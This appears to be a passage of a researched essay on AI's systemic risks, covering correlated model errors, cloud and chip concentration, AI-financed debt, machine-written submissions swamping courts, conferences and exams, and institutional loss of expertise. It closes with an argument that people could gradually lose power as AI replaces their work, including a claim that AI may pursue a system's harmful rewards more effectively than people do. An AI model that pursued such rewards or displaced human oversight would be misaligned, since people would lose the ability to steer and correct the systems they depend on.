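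*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests that the models learn from much the same internet text and similar human feedback, and share a basic design.

Those correlations are less alarming than they look. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70 per cent chance and it does not happen, their errors are identical, although neither made a mistake. Some agreement is also expected because some questions are harder than others. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measure of monoculture depends on how one assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions one compares. An employer could usefully compare the models' errors with those of the human recruiters they might replace, who also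 share prejudices.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warned that programmers who rely on the same AI assistants might receive similar code, and so build the same security flaws into several large companies' products. This was a prediction, but AI now writes far more code than it did in 2024.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted internet services for about fifteen hours. Two automated processes had interfered with each other and erased the network address of a database that many other Amazon services relied on. The failure interrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, Lloyds Bank and the website of the British tax authority. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft took down Alaska Airlines' website, and the Scottish Parliament postponed votes because its electronic voting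 system was not working.

Competing AI suppliers may depend on the same company. On 18 November 2025, an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. The crash made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many people. An office that kept Claude's website as a backup for ChatGPT's could have lost both, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with different models.

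Backups can also be too close together. Cloud customers often spread their systems over several data centres in one region, which protects them if one building fails but not if an attack hits two. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and disrupted cloud services there.

A supplier can also be unable to keep up with demand. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run short of computing power, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*.

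AI outages have probably done limited damage so far because most people still use AI lightly and can manage without it for a day. The customer support agents described earlier kept some of their improvement when their AI assistant went down. But a firm that had stopped hiring and training people for the work would have nobody to take over during an outage.

### Faults that spread between agents

The hospital example assumes that organisations with different suppliers fail independently. They may not if their AI agents work together, because one agent's mistake could spread to others even when no shared system has broken down.

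Suppose one insurer's AI agent misreads a repair bill and enters the wrong amount in a file that other insurers' agents also use. If those agents accept the amount without checking it, several insurers make the same mistake even though each uses a different AI supplier. The risk would be greatest where agents from many firms handle the same files, as they might with insurance claims or freight orders.

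### The open-weight reply

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot then withdraw that copy, raise its price or break it with a bad update. Customers can reach closed models only through the developer or its partners, but if open-weight models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, no supplier can exploit its customers for long.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4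 November.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to published questions, even unintentionally, so the longer figure may be closer to what customers experience. Even a ten-month lag limits what a closed supplier can charge for work that last year's best model did well.

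Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. Prices may not keep falling. In August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its price for output by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6, the first increase in an open model's list price. Because DeepSeek's models are open, other companies can host them and charge less, which they could not do with a closed model.

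Several AI developers compete for this business, and some customers move easily between them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Google received the most requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it in August. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. But half the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, which suggests many others could switch some of their work too.

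### What open models leave untouched

Open models do not prevent monoculture. If thousands of firms download the same model, they all get the same blind spots, and nobody can correct every copy at once. Use of open models may also be concentrated. According to the newsletter Interconnects, closed models have four substantive providers and open models have many more, but most use of open models still goes to a few of them.

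Running a model also takes equipment and skill. Mozilla found that open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach everyday use in a product. When asked about obstacles, 27 per cent of developers named the cost of infrastructure or computing and 26 per cent security, privacy or legal compliance, while only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. The best model that runs on a single server scores 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip 23 points below. A firm that wants a leading open model will therefore often rent computers to run it, quite possibly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

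The reply is weakest for chips. Nvidia's customers are beginning to try alternatives, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*, but TSMC makes AMD's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Samsung may become a second source, as it is the reported manufacturer of Anthropic's planned chip, according to Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*. Competition law may help customers leave a cloud provider, but a new chip factory takes years to build. Foreign customers have a further worry, since 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

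If an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories, the chips already in data centres would keep working, so AI services would not stop immediately. But Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon would all run out of new chips within months. Customers would then compete for a nearly fixed amount of computing power, and firms that could not afford it would be unable to run even excellent free models.

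## Could the AI investment boom end in a financial crisis?

In 2026, companies that feared running short of computing power borrowed heavily to order it early. They must pay for data centres now, but the revenue from them depends on customers who mostly still use AI lightly. If that revenue comes late, AI shares will probably fall. A financial crisis would also require the losses to reach lenders who could not bear them.

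### What a delay does to a loan on chips

Carollo and colleagues attribute the building boom to both current and expected future demand. Building for expected demand is the risky part, because chips lose value quickly even when unused.

Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips with $20 million of its own money and an $80 million loan at 8 per cent interest, repaid in five yearly instalments of $20 million. The chips could earn $40 million after running costs in their first year. These earnings and the chips' resale value fall by a quarter each year, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

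| | Customers on time | Two years late | Three years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings during the five-year loan | $122m | $52m | $30m |
| Loan payments due | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Surplus or shortfall | +$22m | −$48m | −$71m |
| Resale value when customers arrive | $100m | $56m | $42m |
| Debt by then, if the company has paid nothing | $80m | $93m | $101m |

If customers come on time, the chips earn more than the loan payments in the first three years, and the surplus covers the shortfall in the last two. If customers come two years late, the company cannot repay the loan, and a lender who seized the chips would recover only $56 million of the $93 million owed. A railway line would be much safer security, because after two years without passengers the debt would be the same but the line would still be worth about what it cost.

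The shortfall depends heavily on how fast the chips' earnings fall. If they fell by only 10 per cent a year, the shortfall after a two-year delay would be $12 million instead of $48 million. Chip makers sometimes take on part of this risk by guaranteeing the lender a minimum resale value, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). But lenders would claim on those guarantees when used chips were cheap and plentiful, which is also when a chip maker would struggle to sell new ones.

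### Perez's cycle

Some historians regard overbuilding as a normal stage in the spread of a major technology. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez divided the period since 1771 into five technological revolutions of roughly half a century each. In her account, each begins with an installation period, when investors dissatisfied with returns in older industries put their money into the new technology. They finance more infrastructure than customers yet want, share prices rise higher than profits justify, and the market crashes. Governments then regulate finance and adapt other institutions. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads through the whole economy and more people share in the gains.

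The British railway mania of the 1840s fits this account well. Between 1844 and 1847 Parliament authorised roughly 9,000 miles of new line, about a third of which was never built. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost more than half their value by 1850. Yet the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to over 6,000 in 1850, and Crafts estimates that steam contributed most to productivity in the following two decades.

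During Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, buyers of railway shares usually paid only a deposit and owed the rest when the company called for it. Many calls came in 1846 and 1847, after share prices had fallen, and investors had to find the cash just as Britain was paying for grain imports after bad harvests. A banking panic followed in October 1847, and the government had to let the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on issuing notes. Historians disagree about how much the railways contributed, but the episode shows how payments promised during a boom can later drain money from the rest of the economy.

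When the dot-com boom ended, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, and several companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt. Later owners used their cables to carry cheap broadband and video. The American recession of 2001 was mild and there was no banking crisis, largely because the losses fell more on shareholders than on banks. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 17 countries over about 140 years and found that bubbles financed by credit led to much deeper recessions than other bubbles did.

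Perez's critics point out that five revolutions are a small number to generalise from, and that one can choose their dates to fit the theory. The latest revolution also fits the theory poorly, because the productivity boom that began in the 1990s was over by about 2004 and a far worse crash came in 2008. Perez later treated 2000 and 2008 as two parts of one turning point, but allowing for an extra crash in this way makes the theory hard to disprove. Perez also regards AI as part of the computer revolution that began in 1971. On that view, the revolution has already had its crash, so the theory does not clearly predict another.

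Even if the pattern holds, an AI crash might leave less of value behind. The buildings, power connections and trained engineers would still be useful, but the chips would be obsolete within several years, unlike railway lines and fibre.

### Debts and promises in 2026

At first, the large cloud companies could pay for data centres mostly from the profits of their other businesses. Their strong cash flows limited their need to borrow until 2026, according to EconoTimes's summary of the Federal Reserve's November financial stability report. Borrowing tied to advanced computing then passed $680 billion by October, about five times the 2023 total.

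*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that AI-related borrowing made up about 31 per cent of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023. Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider fairly safe. The Bank of England puts the share at about 8 per cent, but it counts only the large cloud companies and compares them with all investment-grade corporate borrowers. These companies' bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

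Large technology companies have financial commitments that exceed their debts. The Federal Reserve examined Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, which together had about $800 billion of debt, more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and purchase commitments. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports that the Bank of England's total for debts and commitments is just over $4 trillion, for a slightly different group that includes SpaceX but not the chip makers Broadcom and Nvidia.

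Neither total is a forecast of losses. A promise is also a smaller burden on a company than a debt of the same size. A lease at $100 million a year for 15 years is counted as $1.5 billion, but at 6 per cent interest a company would need only about $970 million today to cover it. It might also never have to pay out on a guarantee.

These promises let weaker companies borrow. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl set up a venture to build a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80 per cent of the venture, and Meta rents the buildings from it. The first leases last four years, but Meta agreed to make a capped payment if it leaves within 16 years and the site has lost too much value. Meta can therefore use the data centre without owing the money that built it, although it still bears part of the risk.

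### Circular deals

Cloud companies also invest in AI developers that then buy computing from them. In November 2025, for instance, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips.

When a cloud company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the cloud company's computing, demand can look stronger than it is. Suppose the cloud company invests $10 billion, the developer spends it all, and the computing costs $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit, although no outside customer has paid anything and it has $6 billion less cash than before. If investors value its shares at 25 times its profit, the deal adds $100 billion to its market value.

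That valuation could still prove right. New companies often spend investors' money before they have many customers, and the developer may eventually sell enough AI to pay for its own computing. Until then, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment, a point the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) makes about circular financing in general. If the developer failed, the cloud company would lose both a customer and an investment, and would have spare chips to rent out in a falling market.

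### From AI shares to everyone else

In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (October 2026), Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), described how a crisis might begin. She suggested that disappointing results from AI developers could bring share prices down, and that a cyberattack or an incident with a leading model could shake confidence. In a severe case, the fall in share prices would spread through companies that had borrowed heavily and invested in one another, and then to other countries.

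Shareholders would lose first. Investors who had bought shares with borrowed money would then have to sell more. A hedge fund with $100 million of assets, bought with $80 million of borrowed money and $20 million of its own, would see its own money halve to $10 million if the assets fell by 10 per cent. To restore its original ratio of assets to its own money, it would have to sell $40 million of assets, and it may well choose government bonds because they are easy to sell. Borrowing by American hedge funds is at its highest since records began in 2013, though a small number of funds account for much of it, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article on the Federal Reserve's report. The Bank of England warned in November that heavy losses on shares could lead global investors to sell government debt too, which would raise borrowing costs for governments and home buyers.

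Lenders would suffer next. If investors stopped funding a developer, it might stop paying rent on its data centres, and the companies that built them could default on their debt. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskiest of this debt. 樊 reports that some private lending funds were already limiting withdrawals. Investors in such funds may then sell whatever else they can. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor whom Lichtenberg quotes, warned that opaque financing can worsen a sell-off because investors don't know who bears the losses.

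Banks lend to nearly every kind of business involved in the AI boom. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, private lending funds and the utilities that supply the power. Most of that would be safe even in a bad crash. A 5 per cent loss would be about $50 billion, which the banks could probably absorb. The greater danger is that they would cut lending to unrelated businesses while their other borrowers were also in trouble.

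Pension funds would lose money as both shareholders and lenders. A fund with half its money in shares, and 30 per cent of those shares in AI companies, would lose 7.5 per cent of its assets if AI share prices halved. A rise in government borrowing costs could do more damage. In September 2022, when British government bond prices fell sharply for reasons unrelated to AI, many British pension funds had to sell bonds to meet demands for cash on borrowed positions. Those sales pushed prices down further until the Bank of England started buying bonds.

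A country with no AI industry would still be exposed to a crash. Its savers may own American shares through pension and index funds, and foreign investors who need cash may sell its bonds. It may also export less if richer countries cut their spending. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may already be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would make borrowing more expensive for these countries too.

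### Reasons to expect less damage

Much of the spending comes from some of the most profitable companies in history. Unlike the cable companies of the 1990s, which had little other income, they could survive years of poor returns on AI. Customers also want more computing than suppliers can provide. Carollo and colleagues found that the prices of memory chips and other goods for data centres had risen because production could not keep up with demand, which makes a general glut in 2026 unlikely.

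The financial system also came through a partial test in the third week of November 2026, when the companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value before recovering part of it. Morningstar reports that the Bank of England found only limited effects on other markets, although hedge funds had made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing. The Federal Reserve considers American banks sound, and the ECB thinks euro-area banks are well placed to absorb shocks. The Bank of England was confident enough to announce lower capital requirements for British banks alongside its warning. According to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026), this could allow them to lend £175 billion more.

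These replies are more convincing about the present than about 2028. A shortage of chips today is weak evidence that customers will fill data centres that do not yet exist, and some of the demand comes from developers spending investors' money. The cloud companies' profits protect their own lenders more than they protect people who lent to a smaller developer with no guarantee. The Bank of England also expects AI companies to need even more finance in 2027 and to raise it in riskier markets, so the boom is becoming more dependent on credit.

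As of late 2026, a large fall in AI shares therefore looks quite plausible, and a banking crisis on the scale of 2008 much less plausible. When the New York Fed surveyed 23 market participants in September and October, 87 per cent named AI as a possible threat to the financial system, up from half in the spring. But the survey was small, and those who named AI as a risk did not necessarily expect it to happen.

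### What would tell the two views apart

The rent that companies pay for chips two or three years old would be an early sign of how safe the loans are. If it holds up, demand is keeping pace with supply and the loans are fairly safe. If it falls faster than lenders assumed, they may face losses like those in the table even while the newest chips are fully booked.

Developers could also publish what share of their spending on computing they cover with revenue from customers who are not their investors or suppliers. A rising share would address the main worry about circular deals. Surveys of daily AI use and of firms' spending on AI would show whether those customers are likely to keep buying more.

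The debt also needs watching. A crash would look more like the 2008 financial crisis than the 2001 dot-com bust if weaker data-centre companies had to pay much higher interest than Microsoft or Alphabet, if tenants were trying to delay leases that had not yet begun, or if banks were lending more to the funds that hold the riskiest loans.

Share prices are a poor guide to whether demand is real. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value between late 1999 and 2001, while its annual sales nearly doubled.

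## What does cheap machine-made work do to courts, schools and public agencies?

Even if AI shares crashed, people could still use existing models to produce a job application, an essay or a legal filing in seconds. Many institutions rely on such documents taking effort to write, because the effort limits how many arrive and gives the reader information about the writer. If institutions cope by having AI read the documents, their staff may also stop understanding the decisions they sign.

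### How effort carries information

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly act can reveal something hidden. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but if a good application takes able applicants less effort than it takes weaker ones, there may be a standard that only able applicants find worth reaching. Economists call this costly signalling. It depends on the difference in effort, so a £50 application fee, which is the same for everyone, would put off casual applicants but would not show which of the rest were able.

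Suppose an applicant gains £100 from being taken for an able one, and each page of well-informed, tailored writing costs an able applicant £10 of time and a weaker one £20. An employer who asks for five pages will hear only from able applicants, because a weaker one would spend £100 to gain £100. The able ones spend £50. In general, the cheapest standard that keeps weaker applicants out costs the able ones

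gain × (able applicant's cost per page ÷ weaker applicant's cost per page)

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a page to £4 for able applicants and £5 for weaker ones. The employer has to ask for twenty pages, so able applicants spend £80 even though each page costs less than before. Somebody also has to read four times as much. If AI makes the two costs equal, the employer can't separate the applicants, however many pages it asks for.

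*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses a fuller model in which AI companies also choose their prices, and both outcomes can occur. In one, strong and weak applicants send the same signal and the employer learns nothing. In the other, the employer still identifies every able applicant, but the extra work of standing out outweighs what AI saves. Employers can also ask for evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, but they can run only a limited number of these trials.

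People also submit more applications when each one takes less work. If 100 people compete for ten jobs and each applies for three, an employer receives 30 applications on average. If AI lets everybody apply for all ten, each employer receives 100, though there are still only ten jobs. This overload is a structural risk because anyone who still applied for only three would have a worse chance of getting a job, so nobody has a reason to apply for fewer.

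### Hiring

The most detailed measurements come from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small jobs. Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, raising that score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. The score also helped predict whether the applicant would finish the job.

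After AI tools spread, employers gave tailored applications much less weight, and tailoring no longer predicted who would finish the job. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, people tended to have spent less time on the better-tailored ones. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. AI may not account for all of that increase, since the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site also rose, from 13 to 21 per cent.

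To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any written signal. In this model, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and average wages fell by 5 per cent. The model describes an extreme case; in the actual data, employers filled jobs at 97 per cent of the earlier rate and workers completed them at 99 per cent. The market kept working, though good workers may well have lost out.

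*Labor market signals* (2026), based on two field experiments, found that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most. Those applicants got no more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued a good human-written letter more. Other research that Vaccari cites found that employers were turning to work histories instead of cover letters, which puts young people who don't have a work history yet at a disadvantage.

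Employers who judged applicants by their writing also overlooked some good workers. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on another site, giving some of them software that corrected and polished the text of their CVs but did not generate it. Those with help were 8 per cent more likely to find work, and there was no sign that their employers were less satisfied. A programmer who writes clumsy English may still program well, so the writing in applications sometimes misled employers.

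### A conference with twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026, and it lists 1,665 for 2027.

According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or knowing why anyone studies it. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more if they kept the old rules. Submissions had already grown by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two similar conferences. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, they tripled in a year to 60,000.

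STOC accepted 212 papers in 2026. The table assumes that the number of places stays the same, that each paper needs three reports, and that the 99 members of the 2027 committee write all of them. In practice outside reviewers do part of the work.

| | 800 submissions | 1,665 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of papers accepted | 27% | 13% |
| Reports per committee member | 24 | 50 |

More submissions can lower the quality of what a conference accepts even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose 200 of the 800 papers deserve a place, and reviewers recommend 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. They recommend 240 papers, of which 75 per cent deserve a place. If the 865 additional papers are all weak, the same reviewers recommend about 327, of which only 55 per cent deserve a place. If many of the additional papers are good, the committee must turn away work it would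 once have accepted.

The new rules make submitting a paper harder and riskier again, mainly for people who don't understand their own papers. STOC allows each author at most five submissions, so a mediocre paper may take the place of a better one. Authors must give their names and post the paper publicly, which puts their reputations at stake. They must also record a 20-to-30-minute talk about the work. A researcher who knows the subject can do that in an afternoon, but someone who has only prompted a model may need weeks of study first. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

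These replacements also have drawbacks. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, which could hurt nervous speakers and people who speak little English. An author could also read out a script written by AI. Rules that rely on reputation are harder on outsiders. One paper at the 2026 conference settled a well-known problem about the longest-running small computer programs. Many of its authors gave no affiliation, and some gave only an online nickname. ICLR goes further by limiting newcomers to one submission each, compared with 20 for everyone else.

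Evidence from other fields suggests that signals of quality are becoming less reliable across science. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues examined about two million papers in online archives and found that scientists posted between a third and 60 per cent more papers after they appeared to start using AI. Complex prose had previously been associated with a higher chance of journal publication, but among AI-assisted papers it was associated with a lower chance.

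Reviewers use AI as well. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially altered 7 to 17 per cent of the text in reviews at several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted just before the deadline.

### Courts, consultations and exams

Courts rely on lawyers to check what they file. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Two years later the High Court in London considered an £89 million claim in which the claimant's side had cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research that the client had done with AI. A model can invent a case in seconds, but the other side's lawyers and the judge may each spend an hour confirming that it does not exist.

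By late 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 decisions worldwide that dealt with such material. The list includes only what courts noticed, so it shows that the problem is widespread but can't show what share of filings it affects. A rise in filings is not necessarily bad, because AI may help people bring valid claims, such as a tenant's claim against a landlord, and hearing those claims is part of a court's job. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that poor Americans got too little legal help or none for 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems.

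Public consultations were vulnerable to fake comments years before ChatGPT. When the American telecoms regulator asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent over 7 million under invented names. Many of the fakes were crude, though. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments before Weiss withdrew them, and people who tried to tell them from genuine ones did no better than chance.

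Letters to politicians are no safer from machine-written text. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails almost as often as the students', with a difference of about two percentage points. A large number of letters used to be decent evidence that many voters cared about an issue, but now a model may have written them. This matters less to an official who reads consultation responses for facts and arguments, because a good argument is useful whoever wrote it.

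When a chatbot writes a student's essay, the teacher can't use it to judge the student's ability, and the student misses what writing it would have taught. In 2023, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home psychology exams under 33 invented names. Markers failed to flag 94 per cent of them and on average gave them better marks than real students' work. Supervised exams would let teachers judge students' own work again, but they cannot test whether a student can carry out a long piece of research.

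Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how AI affects learning with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and did no measurable harm to exam results, so the loss came from how students used AI and was avoidable.

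### When staff hand over judgement

Overloaded institutions can use AI to read AI-written submissions. STOC published submissions partly so that reviewers could put them through a language model without breaching confidentiality. An agency with twice as many applications and the same staff will be strongly tempted to use AI this way.

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that such use will eventually ruin the institutions that adopt it. By an institution they mean the shared rules and values of a field such as law or higher education, which give authority to particular courts and universities. They think AI damages institutions in three ways, even when people use it as intended:

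- It weakens expertise. If AI is right, staff get less practice and stop passing on what they know. If it is wrong, somebody has to find and repair the mistakes.
- It cuts short decisions. When software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, the patient may learn only the result. Nobody explains the rule, so nobody can argue that it is unfair or should not apply here.
- It isolates people. Colleagues who consult a machine instead of one another have fewer chances to disagree and to develop a common purpose.

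They call AI a "death sentence for civic institutions".

Some evidence supports the first point. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

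Hartzog and Silbey cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which some 30,000 parents were falsely accused of fraud, as an example of lost accountability. The tax authority used a risk-scoring program to choose which claims to check, and officials could not see why it had picked a family. But people, not the program, had decided that a small mistake on a form could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, and Dutch courts upheld that approach for years. The program helped direct this harsh policy at particular families and made it harder to challenge.

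Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find similar failures in disasters that did not involve AI. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some engineers knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the organisation did not use that knowledge when deciding to launch. Their AI example is an American program that selected patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. Hospitals spend less on Black patients with the same illnesses, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Large organisations evidently lose track of who knows what and who is responsible for what even without AI, and AI adds another point at which responsibility can be lost.

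### Cases where AI helped

AI has made several public agencies more capable, which suggests the damage is not inevitable. California requires its counties to find and strike out old clauses in property deeds that barred non-white people from owning homes. Faiz Surani and colleagues built a model that searched 5.2 million deeds in Santa Clara County for these clauses. It saved an estimated 86,500 hours of reading, which the county could hardly have done otherwise.

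British officials used an AI tool to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry by theme. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, organisers sent AI comments on draft reviews to a random selection of reviewers, and 27 per cent of those who received them revised their reviews. In 2026 the theoretical computer science conference STOC offered authors an optional AI check of their mathematics. Authors could use the results to improve their papers, but the committee did not see them when deciding which papers to accept.

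In all of these cases, people could check the output fairly easily and still made the decision themselves. By contrast, a family that a program has marked as suspicious cannot see the reasoning and suffers the consequences of an error. These narrow successes count against the claim that AI degrades an institution whenever people use it as designed. They don't fully refute Hartzog and Silbey, who are concerned with the effects of many years of use, because none of these projects has run that long.

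Hartzog and Silbey's argument is also partly out of date. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which undercuts the claim that AI "can only look backwards" and cannot take intellectual risks. Hartzog and Silbey infer from that claim that an institution relying on AI will stop adapting. The worry about expertise still holds, and may even be stronger, because a field could go on producing new results while fewer and fewer of its members understood them. STOC's video rule is meant to prevent this.

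Andrew Perlman, a law professor who replied to the essay, reads it as claiming that better governance could not repair the damage, because the cause is built into the technology. His abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. The essay is less consistent than that, since it blames the "current design" of AI systems and predicts ruin if no rules limit their spread, which implies that other designs or suitable rules could reduce the damage.

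### Why the rules come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British Royal Commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same difficulty with AI as an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may entrench a rule that does not work if it acts early, or leave people unprotected if it waits.

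Conferences can partly avoid the dilemma because they rewrite their rules every year. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited authors from using language models to generate text for 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2027 conference allows this if authors disclose it and take responsibility. STOC calls its rules experiments and intends to drop those that fail. School systems cannot change exams so casually, because students spend years preparing for them and universities and employers need to compare results across years. Court procedure also changes slowly, and for good reason, since people in similar cases expect similar treatment.

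Institutions can be slow to adapt even when they know about a problem. In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, *The Atlantic* published an article declaring the college essay dead, yet many universities were still setting unsupervised essays years later. They knew about the problem, but supervised exams need rooms and staff, and lecturers had good educational reasons to keep the essay.

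Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse. Handing judgement to an AI system becomes harder to reverse over time, so it is riskier than it looks in the first few years. An agency that abandons its system after two years can probably find caseworkers who remember how to decide a claim. After fifteen years most of them will have retired, and their replacements may never have decided one alone.

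## Could people lose political power once their work is no longer needed?

As staff forget how to decide claims and their agency comes to depend on its AI, the agency and the government behind it may also come to need people less. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation step by step. It could happen without a rogue AI system or a coup. No society has ever run without its people's work, so the case for this risk rests on history and on reasoning about incentives, and much of it is conjecture.

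### The argument in six claims

The fullest version comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Governments, markets and other large systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need their labour and thought.
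3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

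Most people pay for things out of their wages, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP. If AI replaced most human work, the wages that fund much of this spending would disappear. Unless other income replaced them, customers would also lose most of their influence over what firms produce.

The power of votes depends indirectly on work. An election matters only if officials, police officers and soldiers respect the result. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff public offices and fight, and because citizens can refuse, governments have practical reasons to keep their support. If AI did citizens' work, elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the voters.

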